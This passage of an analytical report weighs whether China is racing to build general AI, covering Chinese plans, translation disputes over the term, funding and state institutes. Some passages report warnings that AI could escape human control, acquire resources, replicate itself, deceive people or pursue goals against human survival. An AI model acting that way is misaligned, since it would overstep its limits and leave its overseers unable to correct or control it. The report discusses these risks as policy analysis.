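# China's AI Programme and the Fear That a Rival State Reaches General AI First

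## The claim and the terms it rests on

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human. Over the past decade, many American developers, officials and strategists have come to argue that the United States must build it quickly or China may build it first. China has had a national AI plan since 2017, and a newer programme, AI Plus, aims to spread the technology through the economy, society and government by 2035. China's strong developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Other states are rarely seen as contenders because almost all the leading developers and most of the world's advanced AI chips are in the United States and China. Britain, France and the Gulf monarchies have good laboratories or a lot of money, but they depend heavily on American chips and often on American owners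 or partners.

President Trump put an official version of the argument into an executive order in December 2025. According to the order, the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and to win it American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). This wording covers all AI, but a narrower version of the argument concerns general AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts this proposal and disputes it.

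Spelled out, the narrower version has four links:

1. The Chinese state is trying to build general AI.
2. It could get there before the United States does.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a large and lasting advantage over everyone else.
4. Therefore the United States has to move fast and cannot afford to slow down.

### What the words mean

"There" is vaguer than the argument suggests, because definitions of general AI differ. Rendall and his co-authors define it as matching "the most competent humans". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform, including tasks that aren't purely mental. A system could meet one definition years before the other. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that put an even chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks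 by 2047, but they add that estimates have shortened quickly since then and that a few writers think general AI has already arrived. If those writers are right, the third link in the argument is weaker, because no country has yet used AI to dominate the rest. People who make the race argument usually mean a more capable kind of AI than these writers do.

The feared system is often superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. General AI is supposed to lead to it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In the reasoning Amadori and colleagues describe, the number and skill of human researchers would stop limiting the pace. Even a shortage of chips might ease once AI systems helped to design better ones. A small lead would then grow. If a follower were six months behind and automated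 research made the leader ten times faster, the leader would make five years of progress at the old pace before the follower reached the same point. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. Sceptics whom Rendall and his co-authors cite answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and everyday use before they change an economy, and that faster research alone doesn't speed up those steps.

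Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and how much a developer has depends mainly on the number and quality of its chips. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on huge quantities of data. For at least a decade, more data and more compute have fairly reliably produced better models. Because compute is physical, governments can count and restrict it much more easily than ideas. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for the year.

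A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so this year's frontier model may be ordinary next year. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* (heise online) describes a voluntary scheme of June 2026 under which American federal agencies are to devise a secret benchmark. The National Security Agency will use it to decide which new models count as frontier models.

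An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, as Brookings notes (using the looser label "open-source"), while the makers of most top American models keep the parameters private. This has some bearing on the third link, because a country whose developers release their best models is not keeping a lead to itself, although those developers could stop releasing them once a lead began to matter.

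The White House has given one of these terms a different meaning. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing one in federal law and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. On a plain reading, that includes a spam filter. The definition may change, since *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal one. For now, an American official who talks of winning SI is talking about AI in general and may have no view about machines that outperform humans at everything.

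It is unclear whether Beijing has accepted the term "super intelligence". After the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry went only as far as saying it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

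### How the links come apart

The first link is about intention, and the evidence for it comes from official texts, budgets and the conduct of the state and its companies. It could be false while the second and third are true, because a private Chinese company might build general AI without the state having sought it, and the state might then take control of it. Rendall and his co-authors judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The word "yet" is important because a government can change its aims faster than a rival can build data centres.

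The second link is about ability, since a state could want general AI badly and still lack the compute to get it first. The useful evidence here comes from measuring how Chinese models score against American ones, how long one side takes to match a level of capability the other has reached, and how many chips each side has and how good they are.

No one can measure the third link directly because the event has not happened, so the case for it rests on strategic analysis, some economics and analogy with earlier technologies. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build superintelligence will hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The third link fails under the two other doctrines they describe. In the "replacement doctrine", AI automates a great deal of work but no state gets a weapon that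 beats all the others. In the "extinction doctrine", superintelligence arrives about as fast and is about as powerful as the dominance camp expects, but humans lose control of it, so coming first brings the winner nothing and may kill everyone. The third link therefore assumes that whoever builds the system will be able to control it, which its supporters do not always state. It could also fail for a more mundane reason, if the runner-up steals the design.

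The fourth link is a recommendation, and it can be wrong even if the first three links are true. Rendall and his co-authors name three dangers in racing: the United States might lose anyway, the race might set off a war, and humans might lose control of what they build. A state can also try to stay ahead of a rival without speeding up its own work, for example by restricting the rival's chips, guarding its own secrets or making an agreement with the rival. Mathematical models of races, war games, the history of earlier weapons races and the record of talks between Washington and Beijing all bear on which of these would work.

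Some people accept part of the argument and reject the rest. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amadori and colleagues quote this line as an example of the dominance doctrine. In September 2026 he argued that companies should deliberately slow the advance of AI capabilities. The two views are compatible, because someone who thinks the advantage would be enormous may also think that the leader should use part of its lead to work on safety.

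Suppose someone gives each of the first three links a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold. All three together then have about a 34% chance. A defender of the race can reasonably argue that even a one-in-three chance of living under a rival's permanent dominance would justify a lot of haste. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to the danger of haste, since even a modest chance that it leads to war or uncontrollable AI is a chance of an immense loss. The decision therefore depends on how much each danger changes when the United States speeds up or slows down, and the first three links alone cannot settle that.

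### Three contests called a race

People use "race" for at least three different contests between the two countries. One is to invent general AI. Another is to spread AI through the economy, into factories, phones, hospitals and offices. A third is to arm their militaries with AI.

The four-link argument needs a contest with something like a finishing line, and only the contest to invent has one. The contest to spread AI has no final winner, and both countries can grow richer from it at once, even as their companies compete for markets. In the contest to arm, strength relative to the other side matters, but much of the work doesn't require general AI. Software that picks out targets for a drone or finds security holes in a network can be narrow AI, which does one kind of job. Rendall and his co-authors observe that international relations scholars have so far written overwhelmingly about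 narrow AI.

A Brookings commentary argues that the two countries are largely pursuing different goals. American companies focus on general AI, while Chinese ones compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. There is good evidence for this. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Chinese robotaxi services are expanding into cities around the world. Chinese firms have also learned to do more with fewer chips, partly because American rules have kept the best ones from them. The commentary adds that Chinese developers talk less about general AI, but the two exceptions it names, the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba, run important companies. The focus on efficiency is also ambiguous evidence, since a developer that wanted general AI but was short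 of compute would also work on efficiency.

Confusing the contests leads to bad inferences. Thousands of humanoid robots coming off Chinese production lines are evidence of strength in manufacturing and adoption, but little evidence of who will first automate AI research. Nor does an American lead on the hardest tests mean that American hospitals or shipyards use AI better than Chinese ones. The contests do affect one another, because adoption brings in revenue that pays for research, and general AI, if it came, might well decide the other two. Because of that last possibility, the people most worried about China tend to care most about invention.

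### From AlphaGo to "whoever wins SI"

Accounts of the AI rivalry between China and the United States usually begin with AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game of Chinese origin that experts had thought computers would need years longer to master. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called this China's Sputnik moment. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American strategists took it as a challenge. A US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned Congress in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

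All of that was about leadership in AI broadly. General AI became the focus after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The congressional commission gave its Manhattan Project advice that November.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and coding. Within days, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. R1 did more than any official document to make the second link believable to people outside the field. It was weaker evidence for the first, because a company had built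 it and then given it away.

The argument became policy in Washington. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, lists the AI Action Plan of July 2025 among the steps towards a United States that "continues to dominate globally". In September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call to slow down, Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Later that month he repeated the line at the United Nations with "SI" added, and claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. The slogan is the third link without its reasoning. The claim of a large lead is in tension with the fourth, because a country that is far ahead can slow down with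 the least risk, unless it would lose its lead as soon as it did.

Trump repeated this message in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, telling a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported. The next day, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would contain or when they would apply.

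For Beijing, the rival that might reach general AI first is the United States. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that the development of AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) points out that he did not name the country, but the reference to the United States was clear. A Chinese strategist can make the same four-link argument with the countries swapped, and could cite official American texts that refer openly to dominance. Scholars call this kind of situation a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind.

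## What Chinese official texts say the aim is

The first link in the argument is that the Chinese state is trying to build general AI. Chinese leaders and ministries publish so much about what they want that readers can find support for whichever aim they expect, whether a race or a campaign for better factories. In November 2026, for example, the army's newspaper ran a commentary, China Military Online's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026), whose title means roughly "striving to be first on the track of intelligentisation". In it, Zhang Xicheng likens preparation for AI-driven war to a quiz question that goes to whoever presses the buzzer first. Despite the language of a race, the commentary is about drones, sensors and command networks and never mentions general AI. It is also an opinion column in a military newspaper, so it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

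### Which texts carry weight

Specialists read a Chinese official text together with its rank. No official table of ranks exists, and the middle of the order is open to argument, but it runs roughly like this from the top:

- A speech by Xi Jinping, who heads the Party, the state and the armed forces. Everyone below quotes it and adjusts their own plans to it.
- A readout of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials. This is the short summary that the Xinhua news agency releases after a meeting or study session.
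- A five-year plan, which the Party's Central Committee outlines, the government drafts and the National People's Congress adopts. It sets priorities for every branch of the state.
- An opinion or plan of the State Council, which instructs ministries and provinces on a single subject. AI Plus is one of these.
- A ministry's document, which might contain a technical standard or the conditions for a subsidy.
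- An article in a Party journal, above all *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's theory magazine. If Xi signs it, it ranks with his speeches. If an academic does, it mainly shows what the editors find acceptable.

A text's rank matters because officials' careers depend on serving their superiors' priorities, so one phrase in a Politburo readout can set more people to work than a magazine essay. But the highest-ranking texts are also the vaguest. Xi talks about seizing the initiative, while provincial departments decide which projects get money. A sentence about general AI from the top is therefore good evidence of the direction leaders want to take, but poor evidence of how much effort is going into it.

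### One term with two meanings

Much of the argument about Chinese aims is about what one expression means, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means general, universal or suitable for every use, and the last four characters mean artificial intelligence. Chinese writers use it to translate "artificial general intelligence". They also use it for general-purpose AI, which can draft a letter, write code and summarise a contract, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. Ordinary chatbots have been general-purpose in this sense for years.

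The context sometimes makes clear what *tongyong* ("general") means. At a meeting in June 2025, China's industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". The contrast with "industry-specific" means that *tongyong* can only mean general-purpose here. Yet *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) counts the meeting as a sign that general AI had entered national industrial strategy. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry helped to found in 2020, clearly uses *tongyong* in its name in the stronger sense, since its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans.

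State media also distinguish general AI from superintelligence, which they call 超级人工智能. An expert interviewed in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* defines AGI as an information-processing tool that generalises well and "approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence". The expert describes superintelligence as more like a living thing, with thoughts that humans might not understand and could not easily control. Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue in the Party's main newspaper, begin by contrasting people's enthusiasm for general AI with their attitude to superintelligence. So a Chinese official who endorses 通用人工智能, even in the stronger sense, has not endorsed superintelligence, the system that American strategists fear most.

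The meaning of the single clause on general AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, depends on the translation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short essays on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan translates the clause as encouraging the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the same collection, says the planners want to "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. If Costigan's translation is right, the planners want researchers to look at ways of developing something that DeepSeek and Alibaba already offer, which gives the first link no support. Triolo's version would make human-level AI a research aim in the state's main planning document and give the link some support, although "explore" is a mild verb.

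Both translations are defensible. The wording slightly favours Triolo's, because exploring pathways to something implies that it has not been reached yet, but "development pathways" is also a stock phrase that Chinese planners use for industries that have existed for decades. Despite her translation, Costigan reads the clause as a cautious reference to AGI in the American sense. The drafters may well have liked a phrase that satisfied both the researchers who want human-level AI and the ministries that want useful software.

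### From the 2017 plan to April 2025

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 already contains the Chinese term for AGI. It appears at the end of a list of theoretical research topics, in a phrase that Johnson translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". He presents this as part of the plan's definition of new-generation AI, which overstates the importance of one research topic among many. Later in the same article he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as using the term, which can't be right because the phrase he quotes contains it.

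In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, called the technology a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to explore its "uncharted zones". He did not mention general AI. Johnson argues that the speech presupposed it, but the same could be said of almost any ambitious speech about basic research.

A clearer endorsement came from the Politburo on 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The meeting was mainly about the economy, but in one sentence of the readout the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, foster an environment for innovation and attach importance to preventing risks. Johnson omits this, although it supports his case better than much of what he includes.

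Even so, the Politburo may only have meant that China needed its own ChatGPT. Less than a month later the Beijing city government published measures to promote "general AI", which Johnson describes. They covered pooling computing power, building training data, funding research on large models and using the results in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. They also called for new paths to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems, so the document uses the term in both senses. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition that drew more than 120 companies, and Anhui province helped to host another with more than 300 teams. Both contests were about applying AI, which suggests the looser sense.

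Xi returned to the subject at a second Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. He told his colleagues to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Xi's phrase has no word for "decisive". 先机 means the initiative, or an early opening, and elsewhere in the article Johnson translates the same phrase as gaining the upper hand. The phrase could also describe competition in an industry such as electric cars, whereas "decisive" implies the third link, the belief that whoever reaches general AI first wins everything.

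The readout of that session also supports the view that China's priorities lie elsewhere. Xinhua's headline emphasised Xi's call for self-reliance and an orientation towards applications, and he asked for software and hardware that China could control without foreign suppliers. A year later, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), a *Qiushi* article by the head of a state research institute, cited Xi's two study sessions and described the faster development of AI as a strategic question for the country. This language suggests that the government cares who leads in AI, but leading in AI is a different aim from building general AI, and in 2025 Xi named only the first.

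### AI Plus and its percentages

The numerical targets in AI Plus concern adoption. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, household robots and wearables. The State Council does not explain what the percentages are percentages of, so officials could probably claim to have met the targets under several definitions. By 2035, China should have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

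In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the percentages as aspirations. They are meant to show Party officials and companies where the central leadership wants them to focus, while ministries and provinces write the detailed plans.

Most of the opinion is about using AI in particular areas: crop breeding, factory supply chains, elder care, diagnosis, public tenders and pollution monitoring. The term general AI does not appear, so Johnson, who still considers the opinion a milestone on the way to it, has to write of "AGI-linked targets" and "AGI-adjacent capabilities". His better evidence is in the parts on research. There the State Council asks for work on basic theory, new model architectures, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and it wants young researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories",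 much as Xi did in 2018. A government would need all of this whether it was pursuing general AI or wanted good industrial software without buying it from Americans.

The State Council also wants Chinese models to be open. It asks universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects and calls AI an "international public good". While this policy lasts, it is hard to reconcile with a plan to reach general AI first and keep it from others.

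Later official progress reports have kept to the same subject. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), written for foreign readers, reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI and more than 600 million people use generative AI. The evidence of success in People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026), from late November, is a new language model that attracts developers from around the world, along with smart cars, robotic arms and driverless trucks in mines.

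### The 15th Five-Year Plan

By March 2026, when the National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, AI had moved to the centre of Chinese economic policy. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He also noted that its tone closely resembles Washington's. The planners write of "fierce international competition" and of winning the strategic initiative, and they want to "accelerate" many AI projects.

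The plan's clause on general AI is modest, since the planners want to accelerate many other things but only to *explore* general AI. Costigan compares the plan with the Government Work Report, which the premier delivers each March to set out the year's tasks. The 2026 report covered AI Plus and open-source models but did not mention general AI. In her view, this makes general AI a longer-term goal, important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the annual report.

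Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) went further. Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, called the 15th Five-Year Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the State Council's 2017 plan was both national and consequential and contains the same six characters. Trivium could fairly reply that an item in a list of mathematical research hardly counts, but not that "general" only meant general-purpose in 2017, because that would also undo its claim about 2026. A narrower claim does seem to hold, that this is the first five-year plan to name general AI and that it treats general AI as something to develop, whereas the 2017 plan listed it as a subject for theorists.

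### Warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have also warned that AI could escape human control, which is mixed evidence for the first link. Officials who issue these warnings must think that very powerful AI is possible, which is one condition for wanting to build it, but they also have a reason to be careful about building it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were describing in September 2026.

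One of the most explicit warnings comes from China's cyberspace regulator, in the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Mint (2026) quotes its warning that AI may make sudden leaps in intelligence, "autonomously acquire external resources, replicate itself and develop self-awareness", and end up competing with humans for control. In the 2026 edition, published on 14 September, the regulator added that AI was becoming better at acting on people's behalf, working in the physical world and deceiving. However, the framework is guidance that companies can ignore without breaking the law, and it stands some way down the ranking.

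Xi's own statement is shorter and carries far more authority. "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the same speech, he warned against a solo performance by one country and asked how humans should live alongside machines that begin to think, and how to maintain safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He gave at least as much attention to access. He objected to countries that stretch national security to restrict AI, which Mint took as a criticism of American chip controls. According to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026), China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, and 29 countries signed up as founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

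Later commentary on the speech strikes a similar balance. Guangming Daily's *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), an essay by two academics from Zhejiang, begins with Xi's questions and mentions guarding against loss of control in a single clause. It then discusses how poorer countries can get networks, data and training.

"Control" also has more than one meaning in these texts. When the State Council asks for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", it may mean AI that humans can stop. In "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控), a phrase common in Chinese technology policy, "controllable" means that no foreign supplier can cut China off. For the security services, control is largely about the Party.

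That last meaning dominates the article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in the cyberspace regulator's magazine. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Near the top of his list, Chen put foreign "hostile forces" who might use deepfakes and bots to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against the Party. He also worried about AI that finds and exploits security flaws, and about leading countries that might use their advantage to monopolise standards and restrict technology. Puel's introduction to a French translation, *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), notes that Chen closely followed Xi's language from July and concludes that the Party worries most about its own hold on politics.

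Chen's article is better evidence of a race than anything in AI Plus. According to Mint, he called AI the core engine of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Chen was writing for Chinese officials, while Xi was speaking to foreign guests in Shanghai, which may explain part of the difference in tone. A day after the article appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook.

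In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi* went further than any of these, with an article on what it called 智能爆发. Many readers translated this as "intelligence explosion", the runaway result that some people expect from recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers took it as a looser "intelligence burst". Their reading is supported by the fact that the usual Chinese term for an intelligence explosion in the technical sense is 智能爆炸. The rest of the warning, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, does not depend on that word. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

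The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and it might reflect only the journal's own view. Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on the national advisory committee for AI strategy, has since been blunter. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, and that he would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post. The exception is important because a system able to rewrite its own goals is close to what people mean by dangerous superintelligence. If followed, Gao's rule would leave China free to pursue general AI but stop it somewhere short of what the article describes.

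### Two readings of the same texts

In October 2025 Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argued that general AI had quietly become central. His best argument is that Beijing wants both breakthroughs at the frontier and adoption across the economy, though outsiders treat these as alternatives. He says Beijing expects each to help the other, because adoption brings growth and political support, while strong general models make the adopted products worth having. If he is right, a long document about AI in farming and hospitals is not evidence against an interest in general AI. He had to rely on local plans and hints in national ones, but five months later the government strengthened his case by putting the term in a five-year plan.

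His method is weaker than his argument. He tends to read 通用 in its stronger sense wherever it occurs, and where the term is missing, as in Xi's 2018 speech, he assumes the ambition is implied. It's hard to think of a Chinese document on advanced AI that would count against him if read this way.

Those who see diffusion and self-reliance as the real aims can cite most of what the texts say. Arcesati contrasts China's effort to spread AI through particular industries with the billions that Americans are investing in superintelligence, and she considers independence in chips to be Beijing's top goal. The Brookings commentary, which found the two countries pursuing different goals, supports the same view. The question remains open, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has staged a debate on it titled *Is China racing to AGI?* But Arcesati wrote before the Congress adopted the plan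 with its clause on general AI, and she also says that Chinese leaders present AI as the ultimate weapon in international competition as well as a public good for the world.

A government whose companies depend on American chips would be unwise to announce a bid for general AI, because the announcement would give Washington a reason to tighten export controls. The absence of the term from AI Plus is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against such a bid than it first appears, though it is not evidence of a hidden one.

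On balance, Costigan's description fits the public texts best. Chinese leaders regard general AI as a direction worth exploring, but they have not staked the country's future on it. They want to lead in AI as a whole, and they say so at the highest level. They have made no public commitment to build human-level AI by a given date, although they do give dates for the spread of smart devices. Reading the texts should make someone less confident if they thought it very likely that Beijing was running a crash programme, or if they thought it had no interest in general AI.

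### Secrecy and money

Public texts would not reveal a secret programme. China's leaders decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb and did not publish the decision. A secret attempt at general AI would probably need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a decision. But a state could still conceal what it was doing inside known data centres.

In AI Plus, the State Council asks for more fiscal support and "patient capital" without naming a sum. Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, finds the 15th Five-Year Plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Local governments are supposed to carry out much of the work, but Arcesati notes that many of them are short of cash. Telepolis.pl's *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom* reported that Xi, in a speech at the Central Party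 School in January 2026, warned provinces against treating AI as a race in spending and subsidies. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks the government works mainly by making it easy for companies to follow its priorities, for instance through procurement rules that favour domestic products, and does not order them to build particular models.

Plans can also understate what will happen. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the same forum that China has tended to set modest clean-energy targets and then far exceed them. The country added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in the five years to 2025, far more than planned. If general AI began to look close and valuable, Chinese companies and officials could just as easily go beyond a clause about exploring pathways. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. Within months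 of the new plan, Anthropic released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically. According to Mint, Chinese officials reacted with alarm and pressed domestic companies to match it.

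## What the Chinese state and Chinese companies are doing

If Beijing had begun a crash programme for general AI, along the lines of the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, outsiders should be able to see at least some of these signs:

- The state takes the best chips away from companies and their customers and puts them into one project, or a very few.
- The work goes secret, and known laboratories or data centres drop out of view.
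- The state drafts leading researchers, who leave their companies and stop turning up at conferences.
- Those researchers stop publishing, and companies stop releasing their best models.

The last sign has a precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this suggested work on a bomb. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has tried a more systematic approach for AI. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a prototype "watchboard", a database of Chinese researchers, institutions and papers meant to help analysts anticipate developments.

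Any one of these signs could have an innocent cause. For example, a government might restrict its researchers' travel only because it fears theft. An innocent explanation would be much less likely if several signs appeared together.

### Public money

A crash programme would certainly need money, but heavy spending is not on the list because China has many reasons to spend on AI. Beijing publishes no total for this spending. In 2024 the central government gave the third phase of its main chip fund 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, and in March planners announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and other fields. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies for chip companies.

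The sum of these figures would mean little. The chip fund supplied almost all of the AI fund's capital, so adding the two funds together counts the same money twice. The trillion yuan is a hoped-for contribution from local governments and private investors. China also wants its own chips for cars, phones and missiles, whether or not it wants general AI.

Estimates of yearly spending differ for similar reasons. CSET researchers put the government's spending on AI research in 2018 at a few billion dollars. In mid-2025, Bank of America analysts estimated that government investment in AI could reach 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) that year. Some of the gap is real growth, but the first figure covers research and the second covers capital investment, including data centres. Neither fully includes the value of tax breaks and cheap land and electricity, which may be large.

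Cities and provinces also buy stakes in companies. In March 2025 state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, a Beijing developer that calls itself Z.ai abroad. Each city wanted some of the industry for itself, which tends to scatter resources.

The state's computing network also spreads computing power across the country. Under a policy called "East Data, West Computing", China builds data centres in inland provinces, where land and energy are plentiful, to serve customers on the coast. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, describe how the China Computing Net pools capacity across provinces so that fewer machines sit idle. This is a sensible way to run hospital software or a city's traffic system, but training a frontier model works best with huge numbers of chips wired closely together. The network gives officials practice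 in directing computing power centrally, which could help in a crash programme, but so far they have used it mainly to distribute that power.

### Institutes that name general AI as their goal

The clearest state-backed bid for general AI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its head, Zhu Songchun, came from the University of California, Los Angeles, and CSET found that he had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at top American and British universities. BIGAI follows what it calls a "small data, big task" approach, which draws on research into the brain and how people think. It avoids the very large language models that OpenAI and Google build.

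Zhu told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. This shows that a well-connected scientist wanted a national effort, and suggests that he didn't think China had one yet, since he was still making the case for it.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, has been closer to the mainstream. It ran Wu Dao, an early Chinese large-model project. At the academy's 2023 conference, its then director described three routes to general AI: large models, agents that learn by acting in an environment, and imitation of the brain. Tang Jie, who helped lead Wu Dao, had co-founded Zhipu by then, so the academy's work has overlapped with private companies' work from early on.

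A third approach, which researchers call "embodiment", combines large models with agents that learn from the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that Wuhan is testing it as a path to general AI, with a nationwide rollout planned. If one of these less familiar approaches worked, the usual signs might not appear, because a project that needs little data and modest computing would not have to gather the country's chips. But there is little evidence yet that any of them works better than large models.

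These institutes have published a lot. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that China's claim to be working towards general AI was genuine. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but a substantial number dealt with technologies that could lead to general AI. These came from a broad range of researchers, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. The Chinese state does pay people to pursue general AI, so the first step in the race argument is true in a weak sense. But a few dozen scientists at one institute and a range of openly published papers fall far short of a crash programme.

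### Who may leave the country

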